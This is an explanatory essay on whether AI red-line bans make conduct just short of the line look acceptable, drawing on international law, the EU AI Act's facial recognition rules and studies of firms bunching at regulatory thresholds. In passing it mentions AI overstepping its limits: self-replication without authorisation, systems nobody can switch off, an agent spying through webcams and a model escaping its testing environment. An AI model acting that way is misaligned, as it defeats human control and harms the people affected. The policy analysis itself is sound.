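# How bright-line AI prohibitions can make everything short of the line look acceptable

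## The objection and what red lines are

An AI red line is a ban on a specific use or behaviour of AI that holds in all circumstances, regardless of costs and benefits. Campaigners, scientists and United Nations officials want governments to agree on a short list of such bans. Common candidates include bans on letting an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons and on building one that copies itself without human authorisation. One objection is that governments and companies will treat the list as permission for everything not on it, and will then cite their compliance as evidence of safety.

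The idea of red lines draws on arms control and international humanitarian law, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). The rules on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines rest on the view that some risks call for prohibition rather than careful management. Global Partners Digital (2026), an organisation that works on human rights and technology, applies the same thinking to AI. It argues that better design or oversight can reduce some harms, but that no safeguard will fix those inherent in a system's purpose. Red lines are for this second kind of harm.

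### Bans on uses and bans on behaviours

A red line can ban a use of AI, which restricts people, or a behaviour, which restricts the system and so falls mainly on whoever builds it. A government that accepts a red line on nuclear launch decisions can still own an AI system able to make them, but must not put it in charge of them. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight co-authors give an example of a banned behaviour, in which an AI agent could help its user by spying through other people's webcams. The agent must not do this, even though the user's request was legitimate.

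Russell and his co-authors expect enforcement to differ too. A use ban would typically work like other laws on human conduct, with penalties after a violation. A behaviour ban can work in advance, as aircraft safety rules do, by requiring the developer to show before deployment that the system will stay within the line.

In practice the categories overlap. The campaigners' sample ban on self-replication covers systems "capable of" replicating themselves, so it bans an ability as well as an act. Abilities come in degrees, so somebody has to set a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability in a model that triggers a ban or extra safeguards. Many existing thresholds trigger only safeguards. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, leading companies promised to name the points at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". Campaigners cite that promise as a precedent,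 but the promise is not a red line in the strict sense, because a company that adequately mitigates the risk may carry on.

National law and the international debate also focus on different things. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that the governments it covered mostly ban uses, and that about half of those bans are legally binding. The international debate is largely about capabilities, with developers having to show that a model lacks dangerous ones. This difference matters for the objection because a regulator who demands evidence before release learns something about the system even when no violation occurs, while one who waits to punish misuse may learn nothing.

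A ban precise enough to enforce will miss part of the danger that prompted it. The researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about whether red lines would work for AI that conducts AI research. One said that the more concrete the line, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the underlying worry. Another called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". The objection concerns whatever is still worrying but falls outside the ban.

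### The Global Call and its deadline

Most of the current discussion goes back to the Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025), which the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced on 22 September 2025 at a UN meeting marking the organisation's 80th anniversary. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, presented it to the UN Security Council the same week, according to Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, whose French Center for AI Safety runs the campaign with the think tank The Future Society. A forerunner, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, came out of a 2024 meeting of scientists in Beijing and had already put the onus on developers to demonstrate that their systems would not cross the lines.

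The Global Call for AI Red Lines, now signed by more than 300 prominent figures, asks governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. It gives examples, including lethal autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and systems that nobody can switch off, but endorses none of them and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

The organisers held six workshops in five countries in the first six months and report that the same six subjects came up each time: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive hacking; lethal autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* points out that mass surveillance is not among them. The campaign does name it elsewhere as a possible red line. The gap is small at this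 stage, but if it survived into a treaty, it would be the kind of omission that worries the critics.

Governments have moved more slowly. In *HRC63*, his opening statement to the Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026, UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk (2026) called for the countries that host AI development or supply it to agree, "at a minimum", on red lines. He also wanted independent verification. He said AI that escapes its testing environment is "too powerful". Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, notes that OpenAI had confirmed such an escape by one of its models in July.

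Two weeks later the leaders and ministers of 21 countries, together with the European Commission, published a joint statement. They called for mandatory testing before release, assessment by outside experts, shared incident reports, and perhaps a new international body to convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. In November Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026; roughly, "Five-year cycle of AI safety talks brought no progress") cited a project called AI100 for the view that rules on AI risk depend on cooperation between Washington and Beijing.

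By early December 2026, weeks before the deadline, governments had not reached the agreement the campaign wanted. The September statement is perhaps the closest they have come, and it is mostly about testing and oversight. The latest appeal from the head of the UN sets a later deadline. On 24 November, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year.

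### A maximum that is also a minimum

A ban sets both a maximum and a minimum, which makes the vocabulary confusing for newcomers. A law against selling milk with more than a certain amount of lead limits how much lead a dairy may leave in the milk, and so also sets the least the dairy must do to limit it. Similarly, a red line on self-replicating AI caps the danger a developer may create and sets a minimum standard of safety, meaning the least a regulated party must do. The developer meets that standard by not doing what is banned.

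Supporters of red lines describe them as a minimum. The Global Call's organisers call them the "lowest common denominator" on which states can agree. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, calls them a "minimum baseline". The objection reflects a fear that no one will do more than this minimum requires.

Part of that fear is about opinion rather than effort. Suppose states ban AI from deciding to launch nuclear weapons. A system that recommends a launch to an officer, who then has three minutes to agree or refuse, may start to look moderate by comparison, even though the system hasn't changed. This is a legitimation effect, in which conduct seems more acceptable because a rule bans something worse but not the conduct itself.

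The objection is easy to think of but has few named advocates. People tend to raise it in passing, and there seems to be no full-length statement of it against the international AI proposals, though the long debates over autonomous weapons and nuclear command may contain one. The closest is probably a report by ARTICLE 19 (2024), a free-expression organisation, which is largely about facial recognition. ARTICLE 19 warns that permissive regulation can have the effect of "encouraging and legitimising" use of the technology. It also notes that some civil society groups have held back from campaigning for red lines because they thought the campaign could end in a permissive law, especially where the state had already invested in the systems.

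Both remarks differ slightly from the objection above. The first comes from a discussion of exemptions written into bans, such as those for criminal investigations, and an exemption permits a use more explicitly than silence does. ARTICLE 19 supports red lines and wrote the report to help campaigners win them.

Supporters reply that red lines are "not a complete solution", as *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* puts it, and that they lay the groundwork for wider cooperation on standards, incident reporting and emergency planning. They think a narrow agreement that rival states can reach is the most practical protection now available against the worst harms.

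### Four claims

The objection and the reply can go back and forth like this indefinitely, partly because the objection combines four claims about what happens once a line exists. Each could be true while the others are false.

One claim is that people read silence as permission. A defence ministry might argue that states discussed AI in nuclear command, chose to ban only the launch decision itself, and therefore accepted everything else. The ministry would be relying on a residual permission, a freedom to act inferred from the absence of a prohibition. The claim fails if courts and governments reject arguments from silence and keep applying other law to whatever the ban leaves out. Drafters can help by adding a savings clause, which states that neither the rule's silence nor compliance with the rule makes other conduct lawful.

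Another claim is that actors move up to the line. This can happen even when everyone reads the law correctly, because a company that used to keep a wide safety margin notices that a thin one is legal and cheaper. The visible sign would be bunching, an unusual concentration of firms or products just on the favourable side of a threshold. But bunching alone does not prove the claim, because the firms in the cluster may have retreated from the far side of the line, which was the purpose of the ban. Refuting the claim would require showing that careful firms kept up their over-compliance (performing better than the rule requires) after the rule arrived.

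The displacement claim is that a red line uses up effort that would have gone elsewhere. Diplomats have limited time, safety teams have limited budgets, and a minister who has just signed a treaty on AI may feel that AI is dealt with. Supporters plainly don't intend this. The civil society group ICNL, for instance, put red lines first in a list of three actions when it addressed the UN's dialogue on AI governance. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Red Line Challenge* presents bans alongside obligations that apply throughout an AI system's life. But intentions are weak evidence here. Better evidence against the claim would be a record of governments and companies adopting a ban and then adding other rules and safety work at least as fast as before.

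Finally, companies and governments may offer compliance as proof of safety. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), which reports on a meeting of 76 experts in London in December 2025, describes a proposal for licensed private inspectors who would award verified systems a "gold standard" seal. The participants hoped that the seal would push companies towards higher standards of care, and it might. But if the inspectors checked only for red lines, a seal on a medical chatbot would show that it won't help to build a nerve agent without showing whether its medical advice is safe. The claim is wrong if buyers, regulators and courts treat the seal as evidence only about red lines, or if passing the inspection takes evidence broad enough to indicate general safety.

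### Compared with what?

This evidence means little without a comparison to what would have happened otherwise. The two alternatives worth considering are no red line at all and a broader regime of safety rules, and the same ban can look good compared with one and bad compared with the other.

In a hypothetical world with no red line, two of twenty companies building advanced AI would release systems that can copy themselves without authorisation, and the other eighteen would test their ordinary systems thoroughly. A ban stops the two, but it also leads five of the eighteen, now officially compliant, to cut back on testing. If an uncontrolled release is a hundred times worse than a poorly tested ordinary system, the ban avoids 200 units of danger and adds five, so it is well worth having. But suppose the same governments would otherwise have required all twenty to make a safety case, which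 is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. If that requirement worked, it would have stopped the two and kept the five testing, so the ban would be the worse option. A supporter and a critic could therefore agree on every number and still disagree about the ban, because they are comparing it with different alternatives.

The comparison with a broader regime is fair only if governments would have adopted one. The experts in London expected governments to avoid binding international constraints, and The Future Society reports that the experts broadly agreed small steps through existing coalitions and laws were more realistic than an ambitious treaty. However, the 21 countries that published the September statement asked for testing and outside assessment a year after the Global Call began. The campaign had evidently not displaced those demands, at least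 among governments willing to sign a statement.

The four claims also depend on the two comparisons to different degrees. The displacement claim makes sense only when a red line is compared with a broader regime, since a ban can't displace rules that nobody was going to make. The claim that silence is read as permission has to be judged first against having no line, because without an agreement there is silence about nuclear launch decisions too. Even in that comparison, a red line isn't always better. The groups that worried about ending up with a permissive law feared a statute that would authorise what they had set out to ban, which would be worse than having no line.

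## What international law permits when a ban is silent

A ministry that reads silence as permission can cite an old legal principle. In August 1926 a French steamer, the Lotus, collided with a Turkish one on the high seas, and eight Turkish nationals drowned. Turkey arrested and convicted a French officer from the Lotus. France objected that only the state whose flag a ship flies may prosecute its crew for what happens on the high seas. The two countries took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice.

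The case depended on which side had to produce a rule. France thought Turkey needed one that permitted the prosecution, while Turkey thought it was free to prosecute unless France could find one that forbade it. The judges divided equally, and in September 1927 the president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey. The judges on the winning side reasoned that international law rests on the consent of states, so a court can't presume limits on their independence, and that France had not shown any such limit. Lawyers have drawn from this the Lotus principle, that a state may do whatever no rule of international law forbids.

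A 1958 convention reserved prosecutions after a collision for the flag state and the accused's own state, so a country in Turkey's position would now normally lose. The principle survived, but lawyers disagree about whether the court ever laid down anything so broad. On a narrow reading, the judges settled only a point about criminal jurisdiction. One of the dissenters, Lord Finlay, thought the parties had asked whether international law authorised the prosecution, not whether it forbade it. In 1951 another judge, Alejandro Alvarez, wrote that the principle had been correct in "the days of absolute sovereignty" but no longer was. Shahabuddeen (1996), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen*, recalled both remarks and doubted that the 1927 court would have left its statement unqualified if it had been thinking about the destruction of the planet.

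### Nuclear weapons and Kosovo

The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was "in any circumstance permitted under international law". In its 1996 advisory opinion, the Court found no rule that specifically authorises nuclear weapons and no comprehensive, universal rule that bans them. It held that using them would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but it could not decide whether a state might lawfully do so in extreme self-defence, with its survival at stake.

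Shahabuddeen thought the Court should have given a definite answer. Anyone who reads its non-answer alongside the Lotus principle can conclude that no ban covers the extreme case and that each state may judge for itself. In a footnote, Shahabuddeen retold a story from Herodotus about King Cambyses of Persia, who asks his judges whether he may marry his sister. They find no law that allows it, but they find one that lets the king do as he pleases.

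Shahabuddeen's own view was that sovereignty exists only within a community of states living side by side, so no state can have a right to destroy that community. He concluded that a state must show that international law authorises an act on that scale, even if no rule bans it. He did not decide whether the Lotus principle still held for smaller matters. Someone who believes that an uncontrolled AI could end civilisation could make the same argument about releasing one, but with less evidence. Shahabuddeen could cite decades of treaties in which the nuclear powers themselves had acknowledged that a nuclear war would devastate all mankind. Governments have put much less on record about AI. The argument also carries less legal weight because he made it in a dissent.

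The principle reappeared in the Court's 2010 advisory opinion on Kosovo. The General Assembly had asked whether Kosovo's declaration of independence was "in accordance with international law". The Court looked for a rule against such declarations, found none and concluded that this one had not violated international law. Simma (2010), in *Declaration of Judge Simma*, agreed with the result but objected to treating "no rule forbids it" as equivalent to "it accords with the law". Conduct that no rule prohibits, he wrote, may be anything from "tolerated" to "permissible" to "desirable", and the Court's method does not distinguish between these. He also thought that the law could be deliberately silent. States may not have regulated something yet, or may never intend to, but they have not approved of it in either case.

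Simma's scale helps show where a legitimation effect would arise. Under a treaty that bans AI from deciding to launch nuclear weapons, a system that recommends a launch to an officer is at most tolerated. The ministry that owns the system will prefer to call it permitted, and its press office may well call it treaty-compliant, which sounds like praise. This can happen without any court misreading the law.

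### Open and closed systems

Whether silence favours the state also depends on the branch of law. Robert Kolb, a professor of international law at the University of Geneva, distinguishes between open and closed systems in the Lieber Institute's *Of Open and Closed Systems* (2026). In an open system a state may do whatever the rules do not prohibit, while in a closed system it may do only what the rules authorise.

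The law of war contains both closed and open systems. The UN Charter bans the use of force, and the generally accepted exceptions are self-defence, authorisation by the Security Council and an invitation from the government concerned. This system is closed because any use of force outside those exceptions is unlawful. Once fighting starts, the rules on weapons and tactics are open, and armies may use whatever isn't banned. Kolb thinks this arrangement is realistic, because states want to prevent war as far as possible but an army at war would ignore rules that left it no room to win. A system can also change type. On the usual reading of nineteenth-century law, states were free to go to war, so the rules on when they could use force used to be open.

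A treaty of AI red lines would be an open system because it would consist of bans. Kolb explains this by comparing how bans and orders are worded. "A state shall not do Y" leaves what he calls a "backroom" behind the rule, in which the state may still do Z. There is no backroom behind "a state shall do X", because an order to do one thing doesn't suggest that the state may do another.

The breadth of a rule matters at least as much as whether it requires or forbids something. A duty to test AI systems for self-replication gives a government no guidance on other dangers, and a minister could use it as easily as a ban to excuse ignoring them. A duty to test for any serious danger is much harder to use that way.

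On Kolb's account, a lawyer who finds a gap in a treaty must check other sources of law before concluding that a state may act. The lawyer must first look for a customary rule, which binds states because they generally follow it and regard it as law. The lawyer must also consider general principles of law and any existing rule that might apply by analogy. Each step can narrow the state's freedom, and the residual permission covers only what remains.

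### A treaty with three bans

Suppose states agree to ban AI systems from copying themselves without authorisation, launching nuclear weapons, or helping someone make a biological weapon. One party then builds an AI system that breaks into foreign computer networks without human direction, and neighbouring states complain.

The government's best reply is that the negotiators discussed hacking, could not agree on it and left it out. If the records confirm this, it is a good argument that the treaty's three bans don't cover hacking. But it doesn't show that the treaty authorises hacking, or even that hacking was lawful before the treaty. States sometimes write treaties about conduct that is already illegal. As Shahabuddeen pointed out, the General Assembly declared genocide a crime under international law in 1946, in the same resolution that called for a convention against it.

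The limits that other law places on the government depend on how it uses the system. If the system cuts off a neighbour's electricity and hospital patients die, the customary bans on using force and on coercive interference in another state's affairs may well apply, whether or not AI is involved. Spying is a harder case because governments disagree about the law. Some hold that an intrusion into their networks can violate their sovereignty, but Britain denies that sovereignty by itself is a rule that a cyber operation can break.

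Human rights law matters if the government uses the system on its own population. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with people's privacy, whatever tool is used. But it binds only states that have joined it, and China has signed but not ratified it.

Even if a private company runs the system, the government may still owe other states due diligence, a duty to take reasonable steps to stop people on its territory from seriously harming them. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible when mines in its waters struck two British warships, because Albania must have known about the mines and gave no warning. Shahabuddeen similarly thought nuclear fallout could violate a neutral country's territory even if every bomb fell elsewhere. But a government can meet this duty even if its efforts fail, and one that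 honestly didn't know what the company was doing may have a defence.

The government has a strong legal case for building the system and keeping it in a laboratory. In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice held that the only rules limiting a state's level of armaments are those the state has accepted. This freedom is more worrying for AI than for tanks because some of the dangers campaigners have in mind, such as loss of control, could arise in the laboratory before anyone decides to use the system.

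The government had almost all of this freedom before the treaty, so the treaty has hardly enlarged it. But the treaty may still have disadvantaged the neighbours. A customary ban on AI hacking could develop only if states came to believe that the law required it, and a record of negotiators declining to ban hacking is evidence that they don't. The omission also weakens any argument by analogy from the three bans. So the objection is right in law on a fairly narrow point, which is that a list of bans can slow the growth of new prohibitions, even though it doesn't repeal existing ones.

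### What drafters can do

The best-known remedy is the Martens Clause, which the Russian delegate Friedrich Martens proposed in 1899 for the preamble to the Hague Convention on land warfare. Under the clause, people caught up in a war remain protected by custom, humanity and the public conscience even where no treaty rule applies. Kolb argues that this narrows the freedom of armies without abolishing it, or as he puts it, "Martens has not killed Lotus". A commander who finds no ban on a weapon must also ask whether using it would be inhumane, and may use it if not.

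The Martens Clause covers armed conflict, so a general AI treaty would need its own version, and anyone invoking it would have to show what the public conscience demands. Shahabuddeen had plenty of evidence that the international community found nuclear weapons unacceptable. He accepted that flame-throwers and napalm also do shocking harm, but nobody had shown the Court similar evidence about them. A new AI behaviour would be more like napalm in this respect, because governments would have had little time to condemn it.

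A savings clause is more specific, and would stop the government in the example from citing the treaty as permission. But it preserves only existing law, so if no other rule covers a hacking system in a laboratory, the government remains as free as it was before.

To fill that gap, the parties have to take on a new duty. They could promise to assess every advanced system for serious dangers before anyone releases it. They could also require a licence for each system and prohibit any system without one. Both duties would restrict states far more than three bans would, and would presumably be harder to agree on.

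Drafters can also put a duty inside a ban. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) does so in its ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people who haven't consented. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not market a system intended to produce either kind of material. They also may not market one that foreseeably and reproducibly produces it, unless the system has reasonable and adequate safeguards. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. Companies therefore have to update their safeguards as the state of the art improves.

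The drafters deliberately left some conduct outside the prohibitions. Developers may still build the technical ability to generate images, and the ban on intimate images does not cover partial nudity or unrealistic depictions. The European Union also included savings language that preserves criminal prosecution and victims' national remedies for violations of privacy and dignity.

### Live facial recognition in the EU

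Campaigners have accused an older EU ban of legitimising what it restricts, which makes it a better test of the objection. Article 5 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) bans police from using "real-time" remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places. In practice this mostly means cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist.

The ban has three exceptions. Police may use the technology to look for missing people and for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may use it to prevent an imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. And they may use it to find suspects in certain listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. The ban is therefore not a red line in the strict sense. According to *Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur,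 applying Article 5 takes a case-by-case assessment, so even the bans without such exceptions are less clear-cut than they look.

The exceptions apply only if a member state passes a law that allows the use, and a state may adopt only some of them or none. Police must also assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system and get approval for each use from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency, they can begin without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours. In Kolb's terms, the legal scheme is closed because the police may not act where national law is silent.

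European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil society groups, had campaigned for a full ban. Its *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024) warns that the law could become a "blueprint" for mass surveillance. No EU country had explicitly allowed live facial recognition in public, and EDRi knew of no data protection authority that had authorised police to use it. A government that wants the technology now has an official list of acceptable purposes and a procedure to follow.

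EDRi concedes that the Act makes live use plainly illegal unless a national law allows it, whereas the older EU directive on police data did not expressly forbid police to process biometric data. It also acknowledges that people can complain to a regulator about violations and that any government can ban the practice completely. EDRi even sees the Act as a useful precedent, since lawmakers accepted that some AI systems have no place in a democracy.

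The Act's drafters tried to prevent the inference that whatever the Act does not ban is lawful. Under Article 5(8), the bans do not affect prohibitions that apply when an AI practice infringes other EU law. Under Recital 63, in the preamble, classifying a system as high-risk "should not be interpreted as indicating" that its use is lawful under other EU or national law. The high-risk category includes police systems used under the exceptions. Another recital, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, applies the same reasoning to companies' compliance with the Act's transparency rules.

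These clauses are weaker than they first appear. Article 5(8) mentions only EU law. The reference to national law is in a recital, which can guide a court's interpretation but is not binding in itself. Recital 38 also treats the rules on live police use as a special regime that regulates the subject exhaustively and displaces the biometric data rules in the police directive. The EU evidently wanted to stop police from finding another legal ground for the cameras, but a government could use the same recital to argue that its opponents can no longer rely on the directive's biometric rules either. That argument could block roughly the kind of challenge EDRi hopes to bring. A court could still strike down a national law for violating fundamental rights.

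Where the Act is silent, regulators have applied other law. The Act does not ban police from running facial recognition on recorded images. In Austria, police compared a protest photograph with a database of more than 600,000 faces and began investigating an innocent person. The country's data protection authority ruled that the police had acted unlawfully, according to *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition* by epicenter.works, the digital rights group that filed the complaint.

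The police ban doesn't cover a supermarket that scans its customers' faces, either, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits such processing with limited exceptions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that regulators had already used the GDPR against some practices that the Act now bans. EDRi argues that the Act itself treats all remote biometric identification by private companies as banned. That seems too strong, because the recital EDRi relies on only says that national authorities have prohibited some uses.

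The Act's effect on governments' willingness to use the technology is harder to judge. In 2024 EDRi expected Germany to be among the countries most open to a full ban. By July 2026 a German parliamentary committee had approved a police bill that would allow AI-based real-time surveillance and biometric monitoring, according to The Munich Eye's *German Federal Police Granted Expanded Surveillance Powers with New Legislation*. The same month, Euronews' *KI-Gesetz der EU* (2026) reported an Italian dispute over facial recognition under the Act. Italy had switched on the real-time version by the start of October (McConvey, 2026, *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition*).

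Both countries fit EDRi's warning that the Act could become a blueprint for surveillance, but their governments may have wanted the technology anyway. Police in London piloted live facial recognition without such a ban, so they had no list of exceptions to encourage them. The Act also requires a national law, so governments must argue in public for something that police might otherwise have introduced quietly. Evidence of a legitimation effect would have to be more specific, such as ministers citing the Act's exceptions as a reason to buy the cameras, or voters becoming more comfortable with them after the Act passed.

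### When members may not go further

Pre-emption occurs when a common rule stops the states bound by it from adopting stricter ones, which limits what their parliaments may do about conduct below the line. A legitimation effect changes what people think of that conduct. The two can look similar, but either can happen without the other.

The European Union wrote the Act partly to let AI products move freely between member states, so Recital 1 rules out national restrictions on AI unless the Act explicitly authorises them. Article 5(5) authorises stricter national laws on remote biometric identification, which is why EDRi can urge its allies to campaign for complete national bans.

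Other bans in the Act have no such provision. The Act prohibits systems that infer people's emotions at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. If an EU country wanted to ban them in shops as well, a manufacturer whose product met the Act's other requirements could argue that the country had no power to keep it out. The country might reply that recital 9 leaves room for national laws with other legitimate aims, such as protecting children. But that recital refers to laws that aren't specific to AI, and a ban on emotion recognition would be. Unless data protection law or some other EU rule supported the ban, the manufacturer could well win, even if every voter in the country opposed the product. A court would then be treating the Act's silence as permission to sell it.

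Article 5(8) would not help the country, because it preserves prohibitions in other EU law, not a parliament's power to create new ones. An international treaty on red lines would not normally cause the same problem, because states that agree on minimum restrictions can still pass stricter laws unless they give up that power. They might give it up if negotiators tied the bans to a trade deal in which each government promised to admit any AI system that complied with them. A sentence modelled on Article 5(5), allowing every party to adopt stricter rules, would prevent that.

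## Whether companies treat a legal minimum as a target

A company that is free to sell a product must still decide how close to the legal limit to operate. The claim that companies move up to the line is about this decision, which economists have studied for decades, mostly in industries far from AI, such as paper-making and nursing homes. A simple model explains much of what they have found.

Suppose the law lets a factory discharge up to 100 units of a pollutant a month. The managers can choose the average discharge, but the monthly figures vary around it because equipment breaks and the weather changes. A lower average costs more to achieve, and any month above 100 brings a fine. The managers accept a 1% chance of exceeding the limit in any given month.

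If the monthly figures follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), 1% of them will be more than 2.33 standard deviations above the average. The standard deviation measures how widely the figures spread. The highest average the managers can choose is therefore 100 minus 2.33 times the standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 10, that is about 77. If better equipment cuts the standard deviation to 2 and the managers raise the average to the new maximum of about 95, the factory pollutes almost a quarter more, despite having much tighter control over its pollution.

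The 1% chance of a breach that the factory accepts depends on the penalties. Suppose each extra unit of average discharge saves it $1,000 a month and a breach costs it $375,000. With a standard deviation of 10, the factory does best at an average of about 77, where one more unit would raise the chance of a breach by roughly 0.27 percentage points and the expected fine by about $1,000. If regulators catch only half of all breaches, the best average rises to about 80, with a 2.2% chance of a breach. Firms run closer to the limit when penalties are weaker or when they control their discharge more tightly.

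On this model, a firm's distance from the limit is weak evidence of its conscience. A factory that averages 77 may look responsible when its managers are only protecting themselves against a bad month. In the model, they have no reason to go lower, which is why radiation protection, for example, adds to its dose limits a duty to reduce doses further where reasonable. The model also leaves out angry neighbours and the managers' own sense of responsibility, which psychologists have studied in experiments on motivation. If real firms stay further from the limit than the model predicts, factors like these are probably the reason.

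### Thresholds that decide who is regulated

Much of the evidence for bunching concerns cut-offs, often based on size, that determine which firms must meet a standard. A firm just below such a cut-off is exempt from the standard rather than barely complying with it.

California requires nursing homes with 100 or more beds to have a registered nurse on site around the clock. Smaller homes may use a licensed vocational nurse, who has less training and earns about $11 an hour less, so the rule can cost a home more than $100,000 a year. *Avoiding Regulation* (Cheng and League, 2026) compared homes in California with homes in other states from 2000 to 2019. In California, 19% of homes had exactly 99 beds, over 16 times the share elsewhere. A Californian home was 158 times as likely to have 99 beds as 100.

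Based on a comparison with the other states, Cheng and League estimate that the homes avoiding the rule would have averaged about 114 beds without it. These homes were more likely than others of similar size to be in poorer and more heavily Hispanic areas, so the lost beds were concentrated there.

The rule also did little for the homes it covered. Homes just above the cut-off had 0.071 more hours of registered nursing per bed per day than homes with 60 to 96 beds, but this gap overstates the rule's effect. The homes that shrank tended to have the fewest nurses, so those that stayed above the cut-off were better staffed to begin with. Once Cheng and League allowed for this, the estimated effect fell to 0.026 hours, which they could not distinguish from zero. They measured total hours, so they would have missed a home that complied by moving nurses from the day shift to the night.

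Japan requires carmakers to meet fuel-economy targets that are easier for heavier cars. The targets drop in steps, so a few extra kilograms can move a car into an easier category. Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, examined the cars sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013 and found that models clustered at the weights where the target drops. At one of these weights, there were more than eight times as many models as they would have expected without the rule. When the government introduced a new schedule in 2009, the clusters moved to the new steps.

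Ito and Sallee estimate that carmakers made about 10% of models heavier, by an average of 110 kilograms. Heavier cars burn more fuel, which worked against the rule's purpose, and they are more dangerous to people outside them. By a rough calculation, the extra weight in each year's new cars would cause about 100 more deaths over the cars' lifetimes.

Nursing homes can count their beds, and carmakers can apparently control weight to within ten kilograms. Neither needs a margin for error, so they cluster at the threshold, as the model predicts. Companies have much less control over the value of their shares. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals, put crucial requirements only on companies with at least $75 million of shares held by outside investors. *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*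 (Dharmapala, 2022) found no bunching just below $75 million before the Act, a modest amount from 2003 to 2009, and almost none from 2010 to 2015.

Dharmapala thinks this casts some doubt on widespread claims that the requirements are a heavy burden, but notes that nobody can observe what it costs a company to hold its share value down. Share prices are hard to control, which may explain why the bunching was modest, but not why it faded. Perhaps companies found compliance cheaper with practice.

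AI law has cut-offs too. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 calculations. That classification brings extra duties. A developer can plan the amount of computation almost as precisely as a nursing home can plan its number of beds. But a red line in the strict sense binds everyone, including developers of small models, so these studies apply to it only if negotiators include an exemption based on size.

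### Nursing homes that were already above the minimum

Many American states also set a minimum standard for nursing homes of every size, measured in nursing hours per resident per day. Residents' advocates have worried about these minimums in much the same way that critics worry about AI red lines. When the US government issued the first national minimum in April 2024, Sam Brooks of the National Consumer Voice for Quality Long-Term Care welcomed it but wanted to be sure that "the minimum doesn't become a ceiling", according to Modern Healthcare's *Nursing homes blast staffing final rule* (2024). The Trump administration repealed the national minimum before it took effect, so the evidence comes from the states.

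Chen and Grabowski (2015), in *Intended and Unintended Consequences of Minimum Staffing Standards for Nursing Homes*, studied California and Ohio, which had both tightened their minimum staffing standards. According to the trade publication McKnight's, they used more than 45,000 yearly observations of homes from 1996 to 2006, including, for comparison, homes in states without a minimum. Nursing hours rose by 5% on average, and inspectors found fewer severe deficiencies. The worst-staffed quarter of homes were the most likely to add staff and improve their care, but the best-staffed quarter cut their nurse aides' hours.

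That cut is what the objection predicts, and there is similar evidence from New Mexico and Vermont, which introduced their first minimums for total nursing hours in 2000 and 2001. Homes below the new minimum added an average of 0.31 hours per resident per day, while homes that had been more than 10% above it cut 0.30 hours, or 18 minutes. The well-staffed homes had started about 0.9 hours above the minimum, so they gave up around a third of their margin. The minimum seems to have led them to reduce staffing towards it, but not all the way down to it.

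The figures from New Mexico and Vermont come from only 104 homes, and the cut is no longer statistically significant if the analysis includes separate time trends for the two states. Some of the change may also be regression to the mean. Homes that happen to be unusually well or poorly staffed when researchers first measure them will probably look closer to average later, with or without a new law. This would produce a fall at the top and a rise at the bottom of roughly equal size, which is close to what happened. Chen and Grabowski's result is less open to this doubt because homes in their comparison states should have drifted in the same way.

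It is also unclear how much the cuts hurt residents. After the minimum took effect, the well-staffed homes in New Mexico and Vermont used physical restraints less, and a smaller share of their residents developed stiffened joints from lack of movement. The lost hours may have done little good, or residents may have lost things that inspectors don't record, such as company.

Because the minimums in California and Ohio treated all direct-care staff alike, homes could meet them with aides, who are cheaper than professional nurses. Chen and Grabowski found that, as another side effect, the share of professional nurses fell and homes employed fewer people in indirect care, whose hours did not count. Which staff count toward a minimum can matter more than how high it is. *Do Minimum Quality Standards Improve Quality?*, which covers the whole country from 1996 to 2005, found that requiring another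 half-hour of licensed nursing per resident per day raised the quality of care by 25%, mainly because low-quality homes improved. It found no significant effect from minimums for direct-care staff in general.

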